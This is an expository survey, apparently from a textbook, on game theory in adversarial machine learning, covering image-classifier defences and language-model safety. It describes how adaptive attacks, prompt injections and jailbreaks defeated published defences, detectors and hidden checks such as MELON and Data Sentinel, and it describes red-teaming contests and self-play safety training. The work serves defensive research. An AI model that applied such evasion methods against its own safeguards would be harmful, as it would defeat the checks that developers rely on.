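Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, ask whether a rational defender would use adversarial training at all. The defender chooses between an ordinary network and a robust one, and the attacker can alter at most a share *r* of the inputs. Let Δ_acc be the accuracy that the robust network loses on unaltered inputs and Δ_rob the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. If all errors cost the same and both networks cost the same to run, the robust network is worth using only if

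$$r\;>\;\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}.$$

They applied this to the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues and put the threshold at about 17%, though the published accuracies give 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%. For networks trained with a faster method at several settings, they found that an ordinary network was best when less than about 10% of inputs were attacked, one robust network was best between 10% and 30%, and a more robust one was best above 30%. The other two settings were never the best choice.

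Samsinger and colleagues suggest that the real share may be as low as 1%, which would rule out all of these defences. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input is *k* times as harmful as an ordinary error, Δ_rob in the formula becomes *k*Δ_rob. For the networks of Mądry and colleagues, the threshold falls to 1.8% when *k* is 10 and 0.2% when *k* is 100. Letting an attacker past a face-recognition lock may well do a hundred times as much harm as wrongly rejecting the owner.

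Robust networks have also improved since then. For the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the threshold would be about 4% even with equal costs, if a comparable ordinary network scored 97% on unaltered images and 0% on attacked ones.

The attacker's decision depends on its own costs. Let *O* be the cost of making an attack, *R*₊ the gain from success and *R*₋ the penalty for failure. Attacking pays if the probability of success is above

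$$\mu=\frac{O+R_-}{R_++R_-}.$$

With a cost of 1, a gain of 10 and no penalty for failure, an attack is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. Attacks on the robust network of Mądry and colleagues succeed 54.2% of the time, so the attacker always attacks. If a failed attack carries a penalty of 20, the required success rate rises to 70%. The attacker then attacks only the ordinary network, where attacks succeed 96.5% of the time.

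In that second case, a mixed equilibrium exists if the attacker can alter enough of the inputs. But Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such equilibria matter in practice, because they are very unstable. They expect *μ* to be close to zero, because attackers rarely face punishment and have low computing costs. Every attacker who can attack will then do so, and the defender mainly needs to know *r*. Samsinger and colleagues admit that neither side knows *r* in practice.

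### What each side believes about the other

All these equilibrium models assume that each player knows the other's payoffs. Strictly, they require common knowledge, meaning that each player also knows that the other knows, and so on. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice but think that each side can make "a rough guess". In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek reject as unrealistic the related assumption that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and study attackers who have to reverse-engineer it.

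A defender may be unable to estimate an attacker's costs even from a large archive of email. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the sender's cost of altering messages from newer mail they had set aside for this purpose. Changing the assumed cost barely affected the filter's score on that mail, but it affected the score on later mail much more. They concluded that the cost was difficult to estimate without labelled examples of the later mail or other knowledge of the senders, and used a fixed value in the remaining experiments.

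John Harsanyi's Bayesian games, from the 1960s, allow for such uncertainty. A player may be one of several types, each with its own payoffs, and each player knows their own type and assigns probabilities to the other's. Suppose the attacker in the screening game gains 8 with probability 1/4 and 4 otherwise. At equilibrium, the defender screens at a rate of 4/5, the low-gain attacker abstains, and the high-gain attacker attacks 80% of the time. Overall, attacks still occur with probability 1/5.

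If the high-gain type has probability only 1/10, the defender screens at a rate of 2/3. The high-gain attacker then always attacks, and the low-gain attacker attacks one time in nine. The screening rate therefore depends on whether the high-gain type is more or less likely than 1/5, and few defenders could estimate that probability accurately. The defender also has to list every type in advance, and the model assumes common knowledge of the type probabilities instead of the payoffs.

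Adversarial risk analysis drops that requirement. David Rios Insua and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*, argue that common knowledge is unrealistic in security and that the defender should treat the attacker's behaviour as one more uncertain quantity to forecast. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Choose probability distributions for the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs.
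2. Draw one value of each at random and compute the attack that would be best for such an attacker.
3. Repeat this many times and use the frequency of each attack as its forecast probability.
4. Choose the defence with the lowest expected cost under this forecast.

For example, suppose the defender announces a screening rate and considers all attacker gains between 2 and 10 equally likely. At a rate of 2/3, every attacker with a gain above 4 attacks, so the probability of an attack is 75% and the defender's expected loss is 1.92. At 4/5, the probability falls to 25% and the expected loss to 1.05. A rate just above 5/6 deters every attacker in the range and lowers the expected loss to about 0.83. But if the true gain is 20, the attacker still attacks and the defender's expected loss is about 1.67.

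The forecast is harder if the attacker can't see the screening rate. The defender then needs a distribution for the attacker's beliefs about the rate, and those beliefs may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes. At some point the analyst has to stop adding levels of belief and assume a distribution. The attacker doesn't have to share the defender's probabilities, but the defender still has to supply its own, often with little data.

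Other models relax the assumption that the attacker always chooses the best option. In a quantal response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In its usual form, an attacker who expects to earn *u* by attacking and 0 by abstaining attacks with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda u}},$$

where *λ* measures how closely the attacker follows its interests. If *λ* is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as *λ* grows, its choice approaches a best response.

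Suppose the attacker's gain is 4 and the attacker knows the screening rate. At a rate of 2/3, *u* is zero, so the attacker attacks half the time for any *λ*, and the defender's expected loss is 1.5. If *λ* is 1, the best rate is about 95%, with an expected loss of 0.99, barely less than under constant screening. If *λ* is 5, the best rate is about 79%, with an expected loss of 0.82. The defender therefore needs to know *λ* as well as the attacker's payoffs. Records of past attacks could help estimate both, but they usually omit attackers who considered attacking and abstained, and attacks that nobody noticed.

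Models of limited reasoning instead assume that players think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, and each higher level plays a best response to the level below. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter fits this pattern, with the naive filter at level 0, the spammer who evades it at level 1, and the filter that anticipates this spammer at level 2. The defender doesn't need to compute an equilibrium, but has to guess the starting rule and the number of steps.

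A defender who misjudges the attacker's level of reasoning can lose heavily. If a level-0 defender in the screening game never screens, a level-1 attacker attacks, a level-2 defender always screens and a level-3 attacker abstains. A level-4 defender therefore doesn't screen, and loses 5 if the attacker is at level 1. In laboratory games, many people seem to reason only one or two steps ahead, but it isn't clear that this applies to criminals who can test a filter repeatedly.

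A defender who has to guess whether a screening rate will deter the attacker can still compute the loss from a wrong guess. In the screening game, an announced rate of 90% deters any attacker whose gain is below 18. The defender's expected loss at that rate is 0.9 if the attacker abstains and 1.4 if it attacks. At a rate just above 2/3, the corresponding losses are about 0.67 and 2.33, while constant screening always gives a loss of 1. Compared with constant screening, the 90% rate lowers the loss by 0.1 if the attacker abstains and raises it by 0.4 if it attacks, so it is better only if the defender is at least 80% sure that the attacker will abstain.

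## Attackers who step outside the assumed game

In the screening game, the attacker could only attack or abstain. A real attacker may find a third option, such as an input the screen fails to recognise, and a min-max guarantee does not cover options outside the strategy set.

A defence that looked robust can fail for two different reasons. The attack may belong to the assumed set, in which case the defender's test was too weak to find it. Or the attacker may do something the set left out. Let *S* be the assumed set and *T* a larger set containing everything a real attacker can do. Write *M*_S and *M*_T for the true worst-case error rates over the two sets, and *A* for the error rate that the defender's own attack finds. Then *A* ≤ *M*_S ≤ *M*_T, and the defender underestimates the danger by

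$$M_T-A\;=\;(M_S-A)\;+\;(M_T-M_S).$$

Suppose the defender's attack finds errors on 20% of inputs, a perfect search of *S* would find them on 35%, and real attackers can cause them on 90%. A better attack algorithm can close the 15-percentage-point gap between 20% and 35%. The other 55 points remain even if the defender searches *S* perfectly or has a certificate for it, because they come from attacks outside *S*.

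### Attacks that the defender's test missed

Attacks such as PGD use the gradient of the loss to change an image. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. The loss then changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD therefore stays at its starting point, and the image looks safe, although a change large enough to make some pixels round differently may still cause an error.

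*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways defences hide the gradient like this. Besides rounding, a defence may randomise the classifier, so that a gradient computed from one draw is misleading, or compute through so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The paper examines nine defences from the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to an attacker with full access to the model, but none had a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues built adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, and reduced six of the seven to accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

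The two remaining defences both used adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The other defence, a variant of adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 16% at about half that budget and kept 15%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. By then, almost every new defence came with its own adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen.

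The table gives examples from both studies. The examples use CIFAR-10 and a budget of about 8/255, except that the resizing defence was tested on ImageNet and the diverse ensemble had a budget of only 0.01.

| Defence | Tested by | Claimed robust accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels encoded as rows of zeros and ones | Athalye and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
| The same encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
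| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Keeping only each layer's largest outputs, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
| Networks combined through an error-correcting code | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained to be diverse | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
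| Blending the image with other images | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 43.9% |

Some of these defences made adversarial training less effective. The network with encoded pixels had a robust accuracy of 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The developers had trained the encoded network using an attack that worked poorly on encoded pixels, so it learned to resist only that weak attack. The blending defence did not reduce robustness, but it added almost nothing to the 42.5% robust accuracy of the underlying network.

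Existing attacks were enough to break the diverse ensemble. Its developers had run PGD for ten steps. Larger steps lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Three restarts brought it to 7%, and a different attack reduced it to zero.

In other cases the optimiser was adequate but had the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues found defenders maximising a loss that could be highest on an input the model still classified correctly. Robey and colleagues found the same fault in cross-entropy. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. If they are right, a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack can expose a weak defence but can't establish that a new one is strong.

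A defender can still catch many bad evaluations by comparing results. An attacker with more freedom can copy a weaker one, so extra freedom should never make attacks less successful. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call a violation of this rule "hardness inversion". For example, the adversarially trained network with encoded pixels scored 80% against an attacker with full access, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network. The error-correcting defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey.

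### The same cycle with language models

Language models take in text and generate more, and many now also act for their users by sending messages or changing files. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping the model will follow them when it reads the material for a user.

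*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against these attacks. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted existing types of automated search to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
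|---|---|---|
| Extra or repeated instructions | 3 | above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Hidden checks on the model's behaviour | 2 | 95% for one, and success in every case for the other |

These rates aren't comparable across defences, because the tests differed. The attacks on detectors also used the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker may not see. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, despite the false alarms.

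Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. MELON, one of the hidden checks, runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. An attack designed without knowledge of this check succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one designed with full knowledge of it.

Data Sentinel, the other hidden check, was trained with a min-max objective. It instructs a model to repeat a secret phrase while ignoring the input, and treats the input as safe if the model succeeds. It missed almost no attacks in its original evaluation, but Nasr and colleagues found inputs that redirected the model's task and still passed the check. Min-max training does not protect against such inputs if the simulated attacker never finds them.

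The defender's claim determines which of the two failures occurred. If it covered every possible text, the successful attacks were inside the strategy set and the original tests were too weak. But a defender who trains only on known attacks has in effect assumed a much smaller set that excludes new attacks.

### A fixed list reverses the order of play

Many of the original evaluations of language models used a fixed list of old attacks. In deployment the defender releases a model and the attacker responds to it. With a fixed list, the attacker has already moved, and the defender can choose whatever works best against that list. For any attack *a*₀ that doesn't depend on the classifier *h*,

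$$\min_h L(h,a_0)\;\le\;\max_a\min_h L(h,a)\;\le\;\min_h\max_a L(h,a).$$

The left side is the lowest loss a defender can achieve against the old attack. The second term is the loss under best play when the attacker commits first, and the third is the loss under best play when the defender does.

In the spam game, suppose the provider tests its filters only against attack 1, the misspelled words. The three losses are 10%, 20% and 50%. Filter A looks best in the test, so the provider installs it. But it is the worse filter, because the spammer can switch to attack 2 and cause 60% errors.

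According to Gilmer and colleagues, the defender has an advantage when an attack procedure ignores the defender's model, because the procedure then produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train a classifier or detector to recognise them. Many detectors of adversarial examples looked successful for this reason until attackers took the detectors into account. Such a detector may still be useful to an operator who can retrain it whenever attacks change, but the operator needs to know how quickly the attacks will change.

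A longer list of attacks helps, and a list of every possible attack would give the true worst case. In the spam game, a list of two attacks is enough to do this. No complete list exists for text, and old attacks are a poor sample of new ones because attackers look for whatever the defence doesn't yet cover.

Even with a good list of attacks, a defender can overestimate robustness by averaging over the images before choosing the strongest attack. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% when the attacker can choose between them for each image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend finding the best attack on each image first and then averaging over the images.

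### Robustness over one set says little about another

A perfect search of *S* doesn't help if the attacker isn't restricted to *S*. Suppose the larger set *T* lets the attacker turn each input into a different new point that no input could reach under *S*. Any classifier can be changed to be wrong at all of these points without changing its worst-case error rate over *S*, because no attacker restricted to *S* can reach them. Its worst-case error rate over *T* is then 100%. Even a very small *M*_S therefore puts no upper limit on *M*_T.

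Real classifiers aren't built to fail in this way, but robustness in one norm still guarantees little robustness in another. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than about 0.031. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.031 always meets this condition, but a slightly longer one might not, because the attacker can put the whole change into a single pixel value. The usual ℓ₂ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about sixteen times as large.

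A defence against attacks bounded in one norm can also leave a classifier more exposed to attacks bounded in another. Suppose one strong feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and each of a hundred weak features equals 0.2 times the label. Classifier A uses only the strong feature, and classifier B averages the weak ones. One attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.3 (an ℓ∞ budget). The other can spread a total change of up to 1.5 across the features in any way (an ℓ₁ budget). The table gives the margins, and a negative margin is an error.

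| | No attack | Every feature by 0.3 | Total change of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Classifier B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.185 |
| One fifth A, four fifths B | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A defender who trains against the ℓ∞ attacker will prefer A, because the weak features are too easy to reverse. The ℓ₁ attacker can then defeat A by using its whole budget on the strong feature. The blend in the last row narrowly withstands both attackers, but its margin would fall to −0.24 if one attacker could make both kinds of change to the same input. Withstanding each attack separately therefore doesn't guarantee withstanding them combined.

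*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) describes the corresponding problem in neural networks as overfitting to the type of perturbation used in training. One response, used by Tramèr and Boneh (2019) in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, is to attack each training input with several types of perturbation and train on the strongest result. This takes more computation because each input needs a separate attack for every type. The 2020 paper proposes covering the types over the course of training instead of all at once.

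Enlarging the set of attacks also makes the worst case harder to find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports that simple ways of combining attacks gave poor and unpredictable robustness against the strongest attack in the union. Training had failed to minimise the worst-case loss even over the attack types it included. The paper's method, which looks for a better trade-off between the types, significantly improved worst-case robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A defender who adds missing attacks to the set may therefore also need a better optimiser.

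A union of this kind can't include attacks that nobody has thought of. Gilmer and colleagues tried a new kind of attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within its ℓ∞ budget. They changed only the background of each image, without limit, and left the digit easy to read, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random position and angle, with no knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

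A larger perturbation budget wouldn't have solved this, because a budget large enough to cover the background changes would also have let the attacker turn one digit into another. The defender would need a set of allowed changes that includes a conspicuous line but excludes a small change that turns a 3 into an 8, and a limit on pixel distance can't define such a set.

Researchers can estimate how a defence copes with unforeseen attacks by leaving some attack types out of training and then testing on them. The estimate covers only types that the researchers could think of, and an attacker may think of others. Three language-model defences trained on known attacks had almost no resistance to new ones when Nasr and colleagues tested them. KataGo did better after it trained on ring positions, but still lost many games to new versions of the same trick.

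### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues object to the assumption that attackers are limited to small perturbations. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences against such perturbations, many of which cited security as their motive, and could not find a real system where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change to a given input.

They sort attackers by what limits them:

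- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the match watchable, but can crop the picture or film it from a television screen. The viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with obvious changes.
- A person on a list of banned visitors needs a disguise that looks natural to a guard. The guard has no original face to compare it with.
- A spammer or malware author has to deliver a particular message or function, and can build the input from scratch.
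- A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

Other common examples are unconvincing because the attacker has an easier option. Researchers often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over takes less effort and no knowledge of machine learning, and the car's designers must prepare for missing signs anyway.

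Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but produces a large change in any of the usual norms, while other changes of the same Euclidean length can be obvious. So even if attacks had to be invisible, a norm would describe that limit badly.

An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to alter it, because the classifier already gets some ordinary test images wrong. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network. An attacker who submits random test images would need about 8 attempts on average to find an error in the adversarially trained network and about 21 in the ordinary one, so by this measure adversarial training made the system less secure.

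Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with this part of the argument in a section of his own. He points out that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them on other models. A one-step gradient attack finds errors in most undefended networks almost every time, although such inputs make up a negligible share of all possible images. This is a good reason not to judge defences by ordinary test errors alone. But the calculation above still holds against an attacker who can choose any starting image and needs only one mistake.

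The narrow game also has strong practical advantages. If a change is small enough, the correct label almost always stays the same, so researchers can score millions of altered images without having anyone check them. With a fixed budget and dataset, they can compare defences over many years, as RobustBench does. Research on language models lacks such a standard, and Nasr and colleagues had to test different defences with different procedures.

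Gilmer and colleagues accept that precise rules encouraged much research. They recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small-norm problem as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to others. By 2018 the best solutions came from optimising the norm-based measure directly, and these solutions did not seem to carry over. A high score on RobustBench is good evidence of progress on the problem it defines. To claim that the same model is more secure in use, a defender has to show that the perturbation budget reflects a limit on real attackers.

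### When the game continues

The one-shot game also leaves out the fact that an attacker can query a deployed classifier many times and learn from each answer. *Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who see only the final label. Such an attacker might start with an image that already gets the desired wrong label and move it step by step towards the original image, using the classifier's answers to keep it on the wrong side of the decision boundary. With enough queries, these attacks can match or surpass attacks that use the model's parameters.

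Operators usually freeze a model after testing it, because retraining could introduce new faults. This gives the attacker a fixed problem to solve, but the operator can still watch the queries. A series of very similar queries is suspicious, even though each one may look harmless alone. The Blacklight defence therefore rejects queries that closely resemble earlier ones. Other researchers then adapted existing attacks to get past it by learning from the rejections.

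*On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2024) argues that adversarial training alone is not a full defence against attackers who query the model. The system must also remember earlier queries and sometimes return something other than the most probable label, such as a refusal or a misleading answer. If it always returns that label, the attacker can rely on every response. The paper also argues that an attacker with a fixed procedure can do arbitrarily badly against an active defence, but that an attacker can learn to get around an active defence that stays fixed. Each side therefore gains by adapting to the other.

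They model this as a Markov game, a game whose state changes as the players act. Here the state could include the queries so far, the attacker's current best image and the defender's latest settings. A strategy specifies what to do in every state, and the payoff depends on the whole sequence of states and actions.

A fixed strategy can be optimal in such games. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that a zero-sum game with finitely many states and options, where later payoffs count for less, has a value. Each player has an optimal, possibly random, strategy that depends only on the current state. An operator who knew this strategy could follow it forever. But Shapley assumed that both players see the state. A real operator doesn't know what the attacker has learned and can't list attacks that nobody has invented yet. No-regret learning can help a defender adapt among known options, but it doesn't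 add new ones.

Patching gives the defender another way to limit harm. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to find a working attack, and the operator takes 5 days to notice and block it, after which the attacker has to start again. The attacker then has a working attack for 5 days out of every 15, or a third of the time. If the operator responds in 1 day instead, this falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Making the model so robust that each search takes 50 days has the same effect, since 5/55 is also 1/11.

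The one-shot game treats all three systems alike if a successful attack exists against each, and it leaves out how their differences affect the attacker's incentives. Suppose searching costs the attacker 1 per day and a working attack earns 3 per day. Against the original system, the attacker searches for 10 days and the attack works for 5, for a profit of 15 − 10 = 5 per cycle. If the defender responds in 1 day, the attacker loses 7 per cycle and has a reason to give up.

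These benefits depend on what the patch blocks. If it stops only the exact attack the operator saw, the attacker might find a variant in 2 days. Even with a response time of 1 day, the system is then once again vulnerable a third of the time. An attacker may also keep several attacks in reserve, or use one so rarely that the operator doesn't notice. More sensitive monitoring would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate users.

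### Evidence from public contests

Public red-teaming contests, in which people compete to make a model break its rules, correctly have the attackers move after the defender. The defence is already running when they start, and they can change their approach after each response. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to hijack AI agents with prompt injections and could watch what the agents did. The organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was present.

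Participants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against one of the defences that add instructions and 69 against MELON. People succeeded in all of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A defender who tests a language model only with automated attacks therefore risks missing attacks that people would find. With images, simple programs had been far better than people at finding adversarial examples.

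The comparison is between one algorithm and the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it is weak evidence about a typical attacker. A challenge also counts as beaten after a single success, even if thousands of other attempts failed. This is the right measure if one success does serious harm. An operator who can block attackers after a few failures would also want to know how many attempts each success took.

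The time needed to break a model also indicates how robust it is. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, interviewed the chief executive of Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers. In its first public contest, in September 2024, participants broke some open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually break them within about a day. He says developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

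On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan opened a larger contest on prompt injections against agents, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for a fixed list.

Success in such contests now takes more technical skill. The best participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, whereas attacks on agents can involve planting material on websites and forums. According to Kahn, the chief executive thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. That probably makes a real attack harder to carry out. It also makes contest results harder to interpret, because a model may survive longer only because fewer capable people are trying to break it.

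## Attacker and defender language models trained together

People in these contests attacked fixed models. Developers can instead have one language model write attacks while another learns to resist them. This is much like adversarial training with images, but several parts of the game are different with text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Its parameters define a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. The attacker's strategy is a policy for producing prompts, and the defender's is a policy for producing replies. Since both policies sample their outputs at random, each player already has something like a mixed strategy.

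Researchers don't limit the attack with a norm, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Instead, they require the attacker to keep the intent of a given starting request, or penalise text that an ordinary model would be very unlikely to write. PGD doesn't work directly on words, because there is no small step from one word to the next. The attacker is therefore usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which it writes many prompts and training makes the successful ones more probable.

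Text also has no fixed list of correct labels, so a judge, usually another language model or a classifier, scores each reply. The players' payoffs depend on these scores.

### A zero-sum game with a judge

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the game as

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr],$$

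where *π*_A is the attacker's policy, *π*_D the defender's, *x* the prompt, *y* the reply and *r* the judge's score, between −1 and 1. Because *r* is a reward and not a loss, the defender maximises it and the attacker minimises it.

The judge scores the reply against the prompt as the attacker wrote it. This is like judging an image classifier by the true label of the altered image. A defender who could choose every reply separately would give each prompt the reply with the highest score, whatever the attacker did. A real network can't do this, because all its replies depend on the same parameters and nobody can check every prompt.

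Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. They assume that the defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply, at least 0 for a safe one, and 0 for a plain refusal. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker could bring the score down to −1 by always sending that prompt. The equilibrium attacker can't improve by switching strategies, so the score must already be −1. But then the defender could raise it to 0 by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the assumption that neither player can gain by switching.

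### What the theorem needs

The proof treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, but the defender in the formula draws replies at random, so the proof doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which some replies are unsafe. Suppose the best safe reply scores 0.2 on prompt A and 1 on prompt B, and an unsafe reply to B scores −1. The attacker always sends A, and the defender gives the best safe reply to it. On B, the defender would give an unsafe reply 30% of the time and the best safe reply otherwise, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The attacker has no reason to switch to B, because 0.4 is higher than 0.2, and the defender has no reason to improve its replies to B, because the attacker never sends it. This is an equilibrium, but a user who sends B ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

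The rewards that Liu and colleagues use in practice close this gap. The defender gains one amount if its reply is harmless and loses that amount otherwise. It gains a second amount if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a benign one, and loses that amount otherwise. If both amounts are 1, the defender receives the rewards below, and the attacker receives their negatives.

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
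|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Every prompt now has a reply worth 2. A defender who always chose it would score 2 against any attacker, so the value of the game is 2. If the defender averaged less than 2 on some prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. At equilibrium, the defender therefore always gives the right kind of reply to every prompt.

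This still relies on the judge. If the judge labels a harmful reply harmless, the attacker gets no reward for provoking it, so training does not discourage it. Liu and colleagues tested for overfitting to the judge by training one model with a different judge and scoring it with the original one. Safety still improved on most measures, which makes simple overfitting less likely. However, the two judges may share some mistakes, and the theorem assumes a judge that is right about every prompt.

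A safe reply must also be available. A chatbot can always refuse, and one that refuses everything satisfies the theorem's conclusion without any training. Refusing works less well for an agent that finds malicious instructions in an email it has to process, because stopping leaves the user's work undone.

An approximate equilibrium can also rule out unsafe replies. Suppose neither player can gain more than *δ* by switching strategies, and keep the proof's simpler rewards and fixed replies. If some prompt gets an unsafe reply, the attacker could switch to it and bring the score to −1, so the current score is at most −1 + *δ*. The defender could raise the score to at least 0, so the current score is at least −*δ*. Both bounds can hold only if *δ* is at least 1/2, so no prompt gets an unsafe reply when *δ* is below 1/2.

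Showing that the attacker can't gain is much harder, because it means covering every prompt anyone could write. Training tries only the prompts its own attacker produces, and KataGo's self-play missed a winning strategy for the same reason. Liu and colleagues also reward the attacker for following a format and keeping the intent of its starting request. They interpret these rewards as limits on the permitted policies. On that reading, the theorem covers only attackers who respect the limits.

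### Self-play in practice

Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model for both roles:

1. In the attacker's role, the model receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise harmful requests and to make benign ones look suspicious.
2. In the defender's role, it sees only the rewritten prompt and replies.
3. The judge labels the prompt and the reply.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared parameters using the rewards from both roles.

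In each role, the model reasons before writing, and the other role never sees this reasoning. Half of the requests go to the defender without being rewritten. The benign requests are there to keep the defender from learning to refuse everything.

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison model was trained on a fixed set of prompts, with no attacker. Training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations.

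| | Original model | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak attacks | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful replies, WildGuardTest attacks | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful replies, HarmBench attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful replies, "Do Anything Now" attacks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Suspicious-looking benign prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
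| Win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play did better than fixed prompts on three of the four sets of attacks and about equally well on the fourth. Without the practice on ordinary conversations, self-play made the model even safer, but the model's win rate on general instructions fell to 21.0%.

The model is nevertheless far from the equilibrium in the theorem. During training, the defender gave harmless replies to nearly all of its training partner's attacks, but other attackers could still get harmful replies. Even the best of the five models on WildJailbreak gave harmful replies to 21% of the attacks in that benchmark. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 76% before training.

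### Separate models and objectives

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues train the attacker and defender as two separate models, a method they call AdvGame. They argue against using one model for both roles because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is itself unsafe. Safety training can also make a model refuse to write attacks. This happened with their Llama model, so they used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker.

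Paulus and colleagues also reject exactly opposed rewards. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins if it gets the defender to write gibberish, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to handle a harmful request. They consider this too easy for the attacker and expect training against it to produce a weak defender. Instead, on a harmful request, they reward the defender for deflecting with safe, related information and the attacker for getting it to comply. On a benign request, these goals are reversed. Neither model is rewarded for gibberish, so the game is general-sum.

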